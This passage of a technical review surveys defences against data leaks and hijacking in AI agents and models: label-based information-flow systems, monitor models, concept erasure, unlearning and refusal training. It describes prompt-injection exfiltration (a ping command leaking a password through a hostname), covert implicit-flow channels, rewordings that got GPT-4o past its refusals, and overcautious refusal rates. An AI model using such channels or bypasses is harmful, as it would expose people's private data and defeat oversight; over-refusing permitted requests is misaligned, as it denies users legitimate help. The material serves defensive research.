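| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Storing data as variables recovered some of the performance lost to the checks, except in the travel tasks, where GPT-4o often used the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. These tests measure how well FIDES resists hijacking, not whether an outsider can infer a fact about someone from what the agent does.

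### What explicit secrecy leaves out

FIDES's guarantee for confidential data is called explicit secrecy. Let d be all the data that the agent's tools can read or change, including messages already sent. Write d₁ ≈ d₂ if two versions of the data differ only in their secret parts, so that an outsider cannot tell them apart. Let g be the combined effect on the data of the tool calls that the agent makes in a run starting from d₁. Explicit secrecy requires that

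g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂) whenever d₁ ≈ d₂.

Costa and colleagues argue that the label checks can ensure that an outsider would see the same result if someone replayed the same tool calls with different secrets. Their argument assumes that the model always gives the same response to the same conversation.

Noninterference is stricter than explicit secrecy because the agent is rerun with the new secrets and can choose different calls. Explicit secrecy keeps the calls fixed, so it doesn't cover what the choice of calls reveals. Such a leak is an implicit flow, like the queue number in the six-line program. Costa and colleagues also leave timing and message length out of their model.

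Suppose a clinic examines a company's staff, and its agent reads each person's medical record. The agent has two tools, each of which sends the employer a fixed notice:

| Medical record | Tool the agent calls | What the employer reads |
|---|---|---|
| No diabetes | Monday notice | The report will arrive on Monday |
| Diabetes | Tuesday notice | The report will arrive on Tuesday |

Neither call contains text from the record, so the check on outgoing text allows both. If the agent had read the record and then typed the notice itself, the text would have inherited the record's label and the check would have blocked it. The record comes from the clinic's own database and counts as trusted, so the rule about trusted sources does not block the calls either. Explicit secrecy also holds, because replaying the call to the Tuesday tool with a healthy person's record would still send the Tuesday notice.

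But an employer who spots the pattern learns who has diabetes. If half the staff have it, each notice reveals one bit. If a tenth have it, the average falls to 0.47 bits, but the employer still learns every person's status with certainty. This can happen without anyone planning a code, since the agent might choose Tuesday because reports on diabetics take longer to prepare.

This leak could not occur if the record stayed in a variable that the model never opened, because the model's choice could not depend on it. In their tests, however, Costa and colleagues hid only untrusted data in variables, so a trusted medical record would have gone straight into the conversation.

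Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property deliberately because, they argue, noninterference would in effect stop an agent from sending anything public once it had read anything secret. They also note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on phones, accept the same compromise. The compromise is reasonable for long documents, which would take many such choices to leak, but one choice is enough to reveal a diagnosis.

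Labels also record where data came from, but not what someone could infer from it. Suppose a woman shares a calendar with her colleagues that shows regular visits to a maternity clinic. An agent could tell those colleagues that she is probably pregnant, and FIDES would not block this, because they are allowed to read everything the statement is based on. To prevent it, someone would have to recognise that the calendar reveals pregnancy and restrict the calendar itself.

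### Answers with a fixed form

An agent sometimes has to learn something from a variable before it can decide what to do. FIDES lets it put a question to a second language model, which can read the variable but cannot call any tools. The agent fixes the form of the answer in advance, and software prevents the second model from producing anything else. The form becomes part of the answer's label, and FIDES orders the forms by how much information they can carry:

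yes/no ⊑ one item from a list ⊑ free text.

The symbol ⊑ means "carries no more than". It lets a policy treat answers from the same source differently, depending on how much they can carry. For example, an agent may need to know whether an untrusted email asks for a meeting. A policy could let it act on a yes/no answer, which cannot carry an attacker's instructions, but not on a free-text summary. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could use the same test to decide whether to release confidential information.

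Like any limit on output size, a one-bit allowance protects a long medical record much better than it protects a yes/no fact in the record, such as whether the patient has diabetes. The label also does not distinguish that question from "Does this patient need a longer appointment?", because both take a yes/no answer. A policy that protects a binary attribute has to specify the question as well as the form of the answer. Someone also has to check the answers, because a model asked about appointments could return the answer to the diabetes question.

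Costa and colleagues did not use fixed-form answers in their main tests, because most of the tasks did not need them. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, object that when a yes/no answer passes the check, a reviewer cannot tell whether it is the release the policy intended or a leak.

Forms with several fields can carry more information than they appear to. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, describe a support agent that extracts a ticket number, a severity and a component from a web page. If there are 10,000 possible ticket numbers, three severities and eight components, the form has 240,000 possible values and can carry 17.9 bits. Kravchenko and colleagues warn that even a short closed list is a channel, and that checking an answer's format does not make its content safe to release.

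### Tracking the agent's choices

Garby and colleagues address implicit flows with the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. Every value in a program has a label, and so does the choice of which instructions to run. If the program uses the medical record to choose between the clinic's two notices, everything it does as a result of that choice takes the record's label. A tool that checks this label before sending would block both notices, even though neither contains text from the record. If the model writes new code after reading the record, that code takes the label too.

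They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language and checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. Changing the secrets cannot change the probabilities of the public results, except by changing how often the program fails to finish, so a program that always finishes leaks nothing through its public results. If a program fails to finish in 2% of runs with one secret and 4% with another, the statistical distance between the public results (half the sum of the differences in their probabilities) is at most 0.03.

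The exception matters for binary attributes. A program that stops with an error for people with diabetes and finishes for everyone else reveals the diagnosis to anyone who sees whether it finished. Garby and colleagues describe a worse form of this leak in CaMeL, an earlier information-flow system, which restarts failed programs from a loop that its labels do not cover. Each restart can reveal another bit, so an attacker could eventually extract a whole secret. Their own agent keeps its retry loop inside the labelled program. It tests its plan on artificial data until the plan works, and only then runs it on the real data.

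On AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, each attempted three times with GPT-5.2, this agent completed 75% of attempts with its checks on. CaMeL completed 37.5% with its checks on and 66.7% with them off. The comparison is rough because there were few tasks and the new agent enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. The agent can also declare untrusted data trustworthy in its plans. When Garby and colleagues removed that option, completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with another model, Qwen3.7-plus. They proved that such declarations cannot weaken the protection of secrets.

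*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), by contrast, completed far fewer tasks with its checks on. In this design, the model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. A checker then follows both the data and the choices through the plan and rejects it if secrets could reach the wrong recipient. Turning on these checks cut attacks on AgentDojo to zero but lowered task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of the loss came from rejecting plans that used untrusted data for important actions, so a company that only wanted to protect confidential data might lose less.

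### Measuring the flow through a model

To keep labels from spreading to everything, *GIF* measures how strongly each stretch of the prompt affects the output. It considers small random changes U to the numbers that represent a stretch of text inside the model, and puts a limit on the mutual information between those changes and the model's next token Y:

I(U;Y) ≤ GIF(τ) + o(τ).

Here τ sets the size of the changes, and o(τ) is an error that becomes negligible compared with τ as τ shrinks. The proof-checking software Lean has also checked this proof. In one example, an applicant's CV contained a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. *GIF* attributed 82 bits of flow to the instruction, 27 to the employer's own hiring criteria and 16 to the rest of the text.

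Those 82 bits measure sensitivity to small changes in the text's internal representation, not information about a person, since a binary attribute carries at most one bit. The guarantee covers only small changes, and replacing "he" with "she" throughout a CV may be a large one. *GIF* can therefore show which passages to check, but a low score does not prove that the output is independent of gender. In tests for hijacking and privacy leaks, it missed very few harmful flows. Combined with a small language model that judged the flagged passages, it matched or outperformed GPT-5.5 alone, at as little as 1/81 of the token cost.

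### Recovering after a blocked action

An agent that reads restricted data loses permissions and normally cannot get them back. APPA offers it ways to continue. When its monitor blocks a call, APPA can show the agent which step is missing, seek approval for that exact call, or have trusted code remove the sensitive details. The agent can also read restricted data in a temporary copy of the conversation, which returns only a form with fixed fields and is then discarded.

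APPA would block both of the clinic's notices once the agent had read the medical record, because it checks the label of the whole conversation, not just the outgoing text. But the agent could read the record in a temporary copy and get back a single yes/no field. If the policy lets that field return without the record's restrictions, the agent can again leak information through its choice of notice. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore promise that every exception is authorised and logged, but do not claim noninterference. Their guarantee does not cover timing or covert signals from a malicious model.

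In 1,320 test runs with three models, no attack on APPA succeeded, and it completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model and the test. The recovery options account for much of this completion rate. On a set of company tasks that Kravchenko and colleagues wrote, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% with all the recovery options, 56.5% without temporary copies and 35% without suggested remedies. The agent remained secure in all three versions.

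All these guarantees depend on correct labels and a check on every way out of the system. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a missing check in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but not before running "ping", which tests whether another computer is reachable. Ping looks up a computer's name on the network before contacting it, so an attacker's hidden instruction could make the agent send out a secret password by putting it in that name.

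### When another model decides what to release

Labels can show that a message might depend on a medical record, but not whether its words reveal anything. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, which uses a language model to judge this. Code intercepts every attempt by the agent to write or share something. If the agent has read protected records and the recipient is neither approved nor banned, a separate model receives those records and the proposed message, and answers "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". This model does not see the conversation, so an outsider cannot use the conversation to argue with it.

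Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless this model wrongly outputs "SAFE". The code therefore guarantees that the check takes place, but the structural scheme still depends on training for a correct verdict on what to release.

To see how much the results depend on the model's verdict, they replaced the model with fixed answers. The table shows the percentage of sensitive items that leaked under one kind of attack and the percentage of harmless requests that the agent completed.

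| Who decides | Items leaked | Harmless requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.5 | 72.4 |
| Always "BLOCKED" | 1.3 | 0 |
| Always "SAFE" | 24.9 | 79.4 |

Without the model's judgement, the system either was useless or leaked a quarter of the items. With it, leakage stayed between 0% and 3.3% across eight kinds of attack, as judged by another language model. But the system was overcautious. When the person concerned was ready to consent, the agent shared the requested information in only 32.7% of cases, compared with 61% to 86% for four prompt-based defences.

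The checking model is better than labels at recognising a paraphrased diagnosis, but it would probably approve both of the clinic's notices. It checks one proposed message at a time, and "The report will arrive on Tuesday" doesn't mention diabetes. Only someone who knew that the agent would have written "Monday" for a healthy person could tell that the message reveals the diagnosis.

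## Training a model not to infer or reveal

FlowSeal uses a second model to catch what the first one should not release. A developer can instead train the first model not to reveal a forbidden attribute, or not to infer it at all. Refusal training teaches the model not to state the attribute when someone asks for it, but does not try to stop the model from inferring it. Erasure tries to remove the attribute from the model's internal numbers. If it removed the attribute completely, the later layers could not reveal it or act on it.

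### Training against an adversary

Song and Shmatikov's adversarial censoring, which had mixed results, belongs to a family of methods that researchers had already tested on tweets. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, divided a network into two parts. An encoder h turns a tweet x into a list of numbers, and a classifier c uses those numbers to answer the permitted question, whose correct answer is y. A third network, the adversary, tries to predict the forbidden attribute a from the same numbers. Let L be the loss, a penalty that grows as predictions get worse. The adversary tries to make L(adv(h(x)), a) small, while the encoder and classifier try to make

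L(c(h(x)), y) − L(adv(h(x)), a)

small. Because of the minus sign, the encoder gains when the adversary does badly.

All three parts train together. Ordinarily, the correction passed from the adversary to the encoder would make the attribute easier to predict. A layer between them multiplies this correction by −λ, so the encoder changes in the opposite direction. A larger λ makes this reversed correction stronger.

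The permitted questions were whether a tweet was positive or negative and whether it mentioned another user. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that the correct answers carried no information about race, gender or age, and a guess at any of these would be right 50% of the time. A program had labeled each tweet by race using the writer's location and choice of words, so race was unusually easy to predict from this text.

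During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, which suggested that the attribute was gone. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker on its output, using the same design as the adversary and the same tweets. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Permitted question | Attribute | Attacker, ordinary training | Attacker, adversarial training | Permitted question, before and after |
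|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4, 64.7 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2, 81.5 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5, 75.6 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7, 72.5 |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the attacker's advantage in the first row but less than a fifth in the third. In the sentiment task, the attacker's accuracy for race was even higher on tweets the encoder had never seen (59.7%).

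This is probably because the encoder only has to hide the attribute from one adversary while both are still training. Once the encoder is frozen, a new attacker has time to learn whatever pattern remains. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, several adversaries at once and higher values of λ. Each helped somewhat, but none removed the attribute completely, and with λ above 5 the network could no longer learn the permitted task. A developer who looked only at the adversary's score would have concluded that the training worked in all four cases.

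### What linear erasure guarantees

Another approach edits the model's internal numbers with a formula instead of training an opponent. The best-known formula comes from *LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure". The formula keeps linear predictors, which multiply each internal number by a weight and add up the results, from recovering the forbidden attribute.

The central theorem is that linear predictors using the internal numbers cannot achieve a lower average loss than the best constant prediction exactly when each number has the same average in every group. This holds for every convex loss, including the usual penalties for training classifiers. An equivalent condition is that each internal number has zero covariance with the attribute.

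The proof in one direction is short. For a convex loss, replacing each person's numbers with their group's average never increases a linear predictor's average loss. If all groups have the same average, this replacement gives everyone the same numbers, so the predictor can do no better than a constant answer.

To equalise the averages, the method replaces a person's numbers x with

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

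Here μ is the average over everyone. W rescales the numbers so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally, P picks out the directions in which the groups' averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. An attribute with two values has at most one such direction, even if the model uses hundreds of numbers. This edit changes the numbers the least of all linear edits that equalise the averages.

A small example shows what the theorem leaves out. Suppose an internal number is 0 for every man, −1 for half the women and 1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, so the formula leaves the number unchanged. But checking whether it is zero still separates every man from every woman. If the groups are equally large, even a single cut-off that labels people above 0.5 as women and everyone else as men is right 75% of the time. This is possible because the theorem limits a predictor's average loss,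 not its share of correct guesses.

This matters inside a deep network because the layers after the edit are not linear. *LEACE* argues that linear erasure may be enough in practice, since networks seem to store many features along linear directions, and it proposes repeating the edit at every layer.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on celebrity photographs with four image models and 85 pairs of attributes. Each pair consisted of an attribute that was the permitted question and one to erase. On the photographs used to fit the formula, a linear probe scored an AUC of exactly 0.5, the level of guessing. On new photographs, linear attackers averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the image model, and small nonlinear networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903.

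The formula guarantees that a linear probe will fail completely on the data used for fitting, so this failure is not evidence of privacy. The guarantee doesn't cover new pictures, which explains why linear attackers did slightly better than chance on them.

### The price when answer and attribute are related

Even a perfect eraser would make some permitted answers worse. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, calculated by how much. Suppose the correct answer to a yes/no question is "yes" for a share p₀ of one group and p₁ of the other. If the output is independent of the group, the service says "yes" to the same share r of both. Its error rate in each group is then at least the gap between r and the true share, so the two error rates satisfy

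Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − r| + |r − p₁| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|.

In the earlier beard example, 40% of men and no women had beards, so if a detector doesn't reveal gender, its error rates for men and women must add up to at least 40 percentage points. The adjusted detector misclassified 20% of each group. Its error rates add up to exactly this minimum, so better training could not have lowered the total without revealing gender.

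The limit applies however a company achieves independence, including by withholding data from the model. It disappears if the correct answer is equally common in both groups, as with the question about glasses. Partial independence reduces the loss of accuracy but does not eliminate it.

A company that cannot accept this loss could settle for zero excess leakage, which permits whatever the correct answer reveals. But an eraser that ignores the correct answer aims at the wrong target. He, Li and colleagues prove this for linear erasure with an identity from statistics. Let R be the internal numbers, A the attribute and C the correct answer. Then

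Cov(R, A) = E[Cov(R, A | C)] + Cov(E[R | C], E[A | C]).

The first term on the right is the average link between R and A among people with the same correct answer. The second is the link that arises because C is related to both. Linear erasure makes the left side zero. If C is related to A, and the average of R still differs between answers, the second term is not zero. The first term must then cancel it, so some excess leakage remains.

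They demonstrated this with 19,237 chest x-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The permitted question was whether a patient had a collapsed lung. The forbidden attribute was whether the x-ray showed a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the x-rays with a tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The table gives AUCs for one of their image models. The last column is for a variant that equalises the averages separately among images with and without a collapsed lung.

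| What someone predicts | No erasure | LEACE | Separate erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the internal numbers alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Collapsed lung, with a linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, with a nonlinear model | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The erased numbers reveal something about the tube beyond what the diagnosis reveals, since the AUC in the second row would otherwise be 0.5. An auditor could miss this excess leakage because the AUC in the first row, 0.804, is lower than the 0.886 obtained from knowing the diagnosis alone.

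Separate erasure recovered most of the lost accuracy for linear models and left excess leakage about the same. Neither method hid the tube from nonlinear attackers. An older technique subtracts the part of the internal numbers that the attribute predicts. It increased leakage, raising a nonlinear attacker's AUC among images with the same diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with no erasure. The medical evidence comes from one pair of attributes, and each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung.

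### Nonlinear erasure and unlearning

It is harder to hide an attribute from nonlinear classifiers than from linear ones. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) called the nonlinear case "largely an open problem". *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) found that earlier nonlinear methods, including adversarial ones, left attributes partly recoverable. In one test, the model's internal representations of short biographies still separated men from women within each profession.

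The Obliviator method measures dependence by searching for two functions, one of the internal numbers and one of the attribute, whose values are correlated. If a rich enough family of functions contains no such pair, the numbers and the attribute are independent. Obliviator reduces this dependence in small steps, and after each step it rearranges the numbers to make the information for the permitted task easier to keep.

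Akbari and colleagues report that this protects against nonlinear attackers and preserves more accuracy than earlier methods at every level of erasure. It also loses less accuracy on more capable language models, whose internal representations separate concepts more cleanly. The guarantee is weaker than the theory suggests because they estimate dependence from a finite sample and assume that any dependence is smooth, so a measured value of zero does not prove that no dependence remains.

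*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports test results that fit Zhao and Gordon's result well. As the useful information became more closely tied to the attribute, attackers still could not guess the attribute better than chance after erasure, but the useful information gradually degraded. Information unrelated to the attribute stayed almost perfectly recoverable. Better erasers can therefore get closer to the limit, but they cannot keep information that is itself a clue to the attribute.

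Unlearning, a related technique, changes a model's weights to remove particular knowledge, but results so far are discouraging. Fine-tuning may only change how a model retrieves a fact, as *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) points out, and reworded questions can then bring the fact back.

*Representational Inertia* (2026) describes a test on three versions of one language model that had unlearned dangerous biology. Replacing some of their internal numbers with the original model's restored the knowledge in all three. For one version, made with a method called ELM, this worked only when the replacement covered almost all of the edited layers. The paper warns that the result does not prove the unlearned models had kept the knowledge, because the original model's numbers may have supplied it.

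Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) add in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that testing a model alone cannot show that information has been removed when the system also has a memory or outside documents, or when the developer later updates it. Unlearning research applies only indirectly to forbidden attributes, because most of it concerns stored facts, whereas estimating race from a new x-ray is a skill. A developer would have to remove that skill without damaging others that depend on the same features.

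### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training is much simpler to apply. A developer shows the model examples of requests it should decline, with suitable replies, and rewards it for responding the same way to similar requests. The model can learn to refuse without losing the ability to answer.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices but still name the source of famous quotations. The model should answer "Abraham Lincoln" if an unknown person recites the opening of the Gettysburg Address, but refuse to name a celebrity who says something ordinary. According to OpenAI, an early version refused 83% of the requests it should have refused, and the released version refused 98%. Correct answers to legitimate requests rose from 70% to 83%. On sensitive traits, the model improved from 60% to 84%.

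Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) report more recent figures in *MultiPriv*. They invented 40 people and made linked images for each, such as faces, identity documents and medical reports. The questions required a model to connect these clues, for example by matching a face to a name, or by linking a medical report to a vehicle licence to find a patient's address. The table gives results in per cent for six of the more than 50 models they tested.

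| Model | Refused | Correct, all questions | Correct, answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 | 46 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | 39 | 56 | 92 |
| QvQ-72B | 9 | 63 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 83 | 87 |
| Qwen3-VL | 1 | 87 | 88 |
| Llama 4 | 0 | 84 | 85 |

GPT-5 has the lowest score over all questions, mainly because it refused so many. When it did answer, it was right 91% of the time, as often as the best of the other models. The questions it refused may have been harder, so this figure may overstate how well it could have answered them. It is still strong evidence that refusal hid an intact ability.

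Refusal rates also depended on factors unrelated to privacy. GPT-5 refused 30% of questions at its lowest reasoning effort and 68% at its highest. At medium effort, it refused 43% of the questions in English and 56% in Chinese. Across the five kinds of English question, its refusal rate ranged from 11% to 93%. In a separate comparison, asking GPT-5 to reason in steps raised its overall accuracy from 52% to 57%, so an innocent change of wording can weaken the protection a little.

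These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may refuse at different rates. Many of the questions also test whether a model will connect documents to a person. A model that reads a name from an identity card might still refuse to guess someone's religion from a face.

### GPT-4o under other instructions

The 98% that OpenAI reports is an average over its own test requests. *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tried to get past the refusals with different instructions. It asked GPT-4o to identify 12 public figures from recordings published after the model's training data ended, and excluded clips whose speaker the model could identify from the words alone. GPT-4o refused between 1.5% and 16.1% of the time, depending on the speaker. When it answered, it correctly identified the poet Ocean Vuong in 11.5% of his clips and Donald Trump in 100%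 of his.

GPT-4o refused all 258 plain requests to identify a speaker's gender, which covered every combination of three wordings, two scenarios and 43 synthetic voices. After modest changes to the instructions, it identified the speaker's gender with 93.2% accuracy in one scenario and 90.7% in the other.

The results for ethnicity followed the same pattern, but the answers were less accurate. The model refused every plain request, but under other instructions it refused only 23% to 57%, depending on the group. It was right in 91.3% of its answers about Black speakers and in none about three of the other groups. A model that often guesses "Black" would score high for Black speakers even if it were poor at the task. Across all seven groups, 38 of its 119 answers (32%) were right, compared with 14% for random guessing.

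The emotion test imitated a workplace, where the EU's AI Act forbids most emotion recognition. Actors spoke neutral sentences in a happy or angry voice, and GPT-4o received one instruction forbidding emotion recognition at work and another demanding it. It should have refused for all 174 recordings, but it refused for only 43.1%. Among those it answered, it recognised 84.6% of the happy voices and 48.3% of the angry ones, the latter no better than guessing between two options. In another version of the test it refused 86.8% of the time, and when it received only transcripts it always refused.

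A further test shows that a customer can easily turn a permitted output into a code. He, Qi and colleagues told the model to propose one salary for men and a lower one for women, and to return only a number. The number matched the speaker's gender for 42 of the 43 voices, although the model had refused to state gender when asked plainly. In this case the customer set up the code without help from the model's designer.

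### When nobody asks about gender

In the promotion experiment, GPT-4o favoured male voices even though every speaker said the same words. Refusal training does not prevent this, because the request never mentions gender and there is nothing to refuse. He, Qi and colleagues also ran three variants with the same 43 voices, and every voice said the same sentence within each test.

| Decision | Answer counted | Male voices | Female voices |
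|---|---|---|---|
| Promote a construction worker? | Yes | 65% | 34.8% |
| Promote a makeup salesperson? | Yes | 45% | 26% |
| Apply to be a carpenter or a housekeeper? | Carpenter | 75% | 69.6% |
| Does the speaker sound confident? | Yes | 100% | 100% |

The model favoured men even for selling makeup, so it was not simply matching voices to stereotypes about jobs. The last two tests showed little or no difference. With so few voices, the evidence for a consistent bias against women is limited. If the voice had no effect on the verdicts, a gap as large as the one for construction workers would still appear in about 7% of such experiments, and the other gaps are smaller.

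The evidence that the voice affects the answer is much stronger. The words were identical, and He, Qi and colleagues always chose the model's most likely output instead of sampling at random, so different verdicts had to come from something in the sound, though not necessarily gender.

OpenAI tried to keep GPT-4o from treating speakers differently based on their voices by training it on a diverse set of voices. In OpenAI's own tests, the model did slightly but not significantly worse on knowledge and common-sense questions with 27 speakers from many countries than with OpenAI's standard voices, and its refusals did not vary between voices. The tests did not cover judgements about the speaker, such as whether to promote someone, where a voice is more likely to matter.

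### The case for transcribing first

He, Qi and colleagues' case for transcribing speech first is strongest for an assistant that sets timers or plays music, because it needs only the words. If two voices produce identical transcripts, the data processing inequality implies that no model given only the transcripts can treat the voices differently under any instructions, including those that got past GPT-4o's refusals.

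The transcript loses whatever spelling does not record. With only a transcript, a language tutor could check grammar and vocabulary but not pronunciation, which requires hearing how the learner forms each sound, where the stress falls and how the pitch rises. For such cases, He, Qi and colleagues suggest passing on part of the sound, for instance after altering the pitch and the resonances that make a voice recognisable. Developers could also disguise the voices in the training data so that the model never learns to connect a voice with a name. Researchers have studied ways to disguise voices, but He, Qi and colleagues say nobody has yet explored them for audio language models.

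One objection to using separate components is that they add complexity, while training a model to refuse is simpler and works the same way for text, images and sound. Another is that image models raise similar risks, so it is odd to single out speech.

They reply to the first objection that refusals are still too easy to bypass, as their own tests illustrate. They reply to the second that speech is a special case, because a system can separate words from a voice far more cleanly than objects from a picture. People can also turn off a camera, but they cannot speak without using their voice. The first reply is persuasive for applications that need only words, but less so for the language tutor, where the developer has to give the model the audio and then rely partly on training. The second objection is a reason to restrict images too, as Microsoft did when it blurred faces.

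After transcription, the words and the transcriber's mistakes can still reveal a speaker's attributes. The company also still holds the recording, so it can run another model on it to make the inferences that transcription prevents this model from making.

### Comparing the three restrictions

The table compares the restrictions as a developer might apply them to a voice assistant. Refusal training and erasure limit a model that receives the recording, while transcription gives the model only a transcript.

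| | Refusal training | Erasure | Transcribing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | None, only measured rates | For linear readers, on the data used for fitting | The model learns nothing from the voice beyond the transcript |
| Inferring | Not prevented | Reduced | Prevented from sound, possible from words |
| Revealing | Reduced when someone asks directly | Reduced | Prevented from sound, possible from words |
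| Acting | Not addressed | Reduced if the decision depends on the erased numbers | Prevented from sound, possible from words |
| Main cost | Refusing legitimate requests | Less accurate answers where they are related to the attribute | Loss of tone, accent and other sounds |
| Who can audit it | Anyone who can send requests | Someone with the internal numbers and labelled examples | Someone who can see what reaches the model |

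Refusals are the easiest to test but also the easiest to misjudge, because an auditor can learn little from a sample about requests unlike those in it. An auditor who saw GPT-4o refuse all 258 plain requests about gender could correctly calculate that it fails on at most about 1% of requests worded that way. But other wordings made it answer with over 90% accuracy, and a determined user will look for such wordings.

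Auditing erasure takes more access and more work. The auditor has to train new attackers, including nonlinear ones, on the model's internal numbers and check how well they infer the forbidden attribute among people with the same correct answer. He, Li and colleagues recommend this test to hospitals that share image data. Even if the attackers fail, this rules out only the kinds of attacker tested.

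If speech is transcribed before it reaches the model, an auditor can read the code to confirm that only text passes through. An outsider can make a rougher check by playing the same sentence in many voices. If the model always returns its most likely answer and the transcripts match, the answers should be identical. Any difference means that something about the voice got through, either as sound or as a transcription error.

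A company can also combine the restrictions. It can transcribe the audio first and also train the model to refuse to guess a speaker's religion from the text. For the language tutor, it can give the model the audio, train it not to comment on the speaker, and allow it to return only a list of mispronounced sounds. Restricting the output to that list would stop the tutor from saying where a learner comes from, but a teacher who knows which sounds are difficult for speakers of each language could often work it out from the list.
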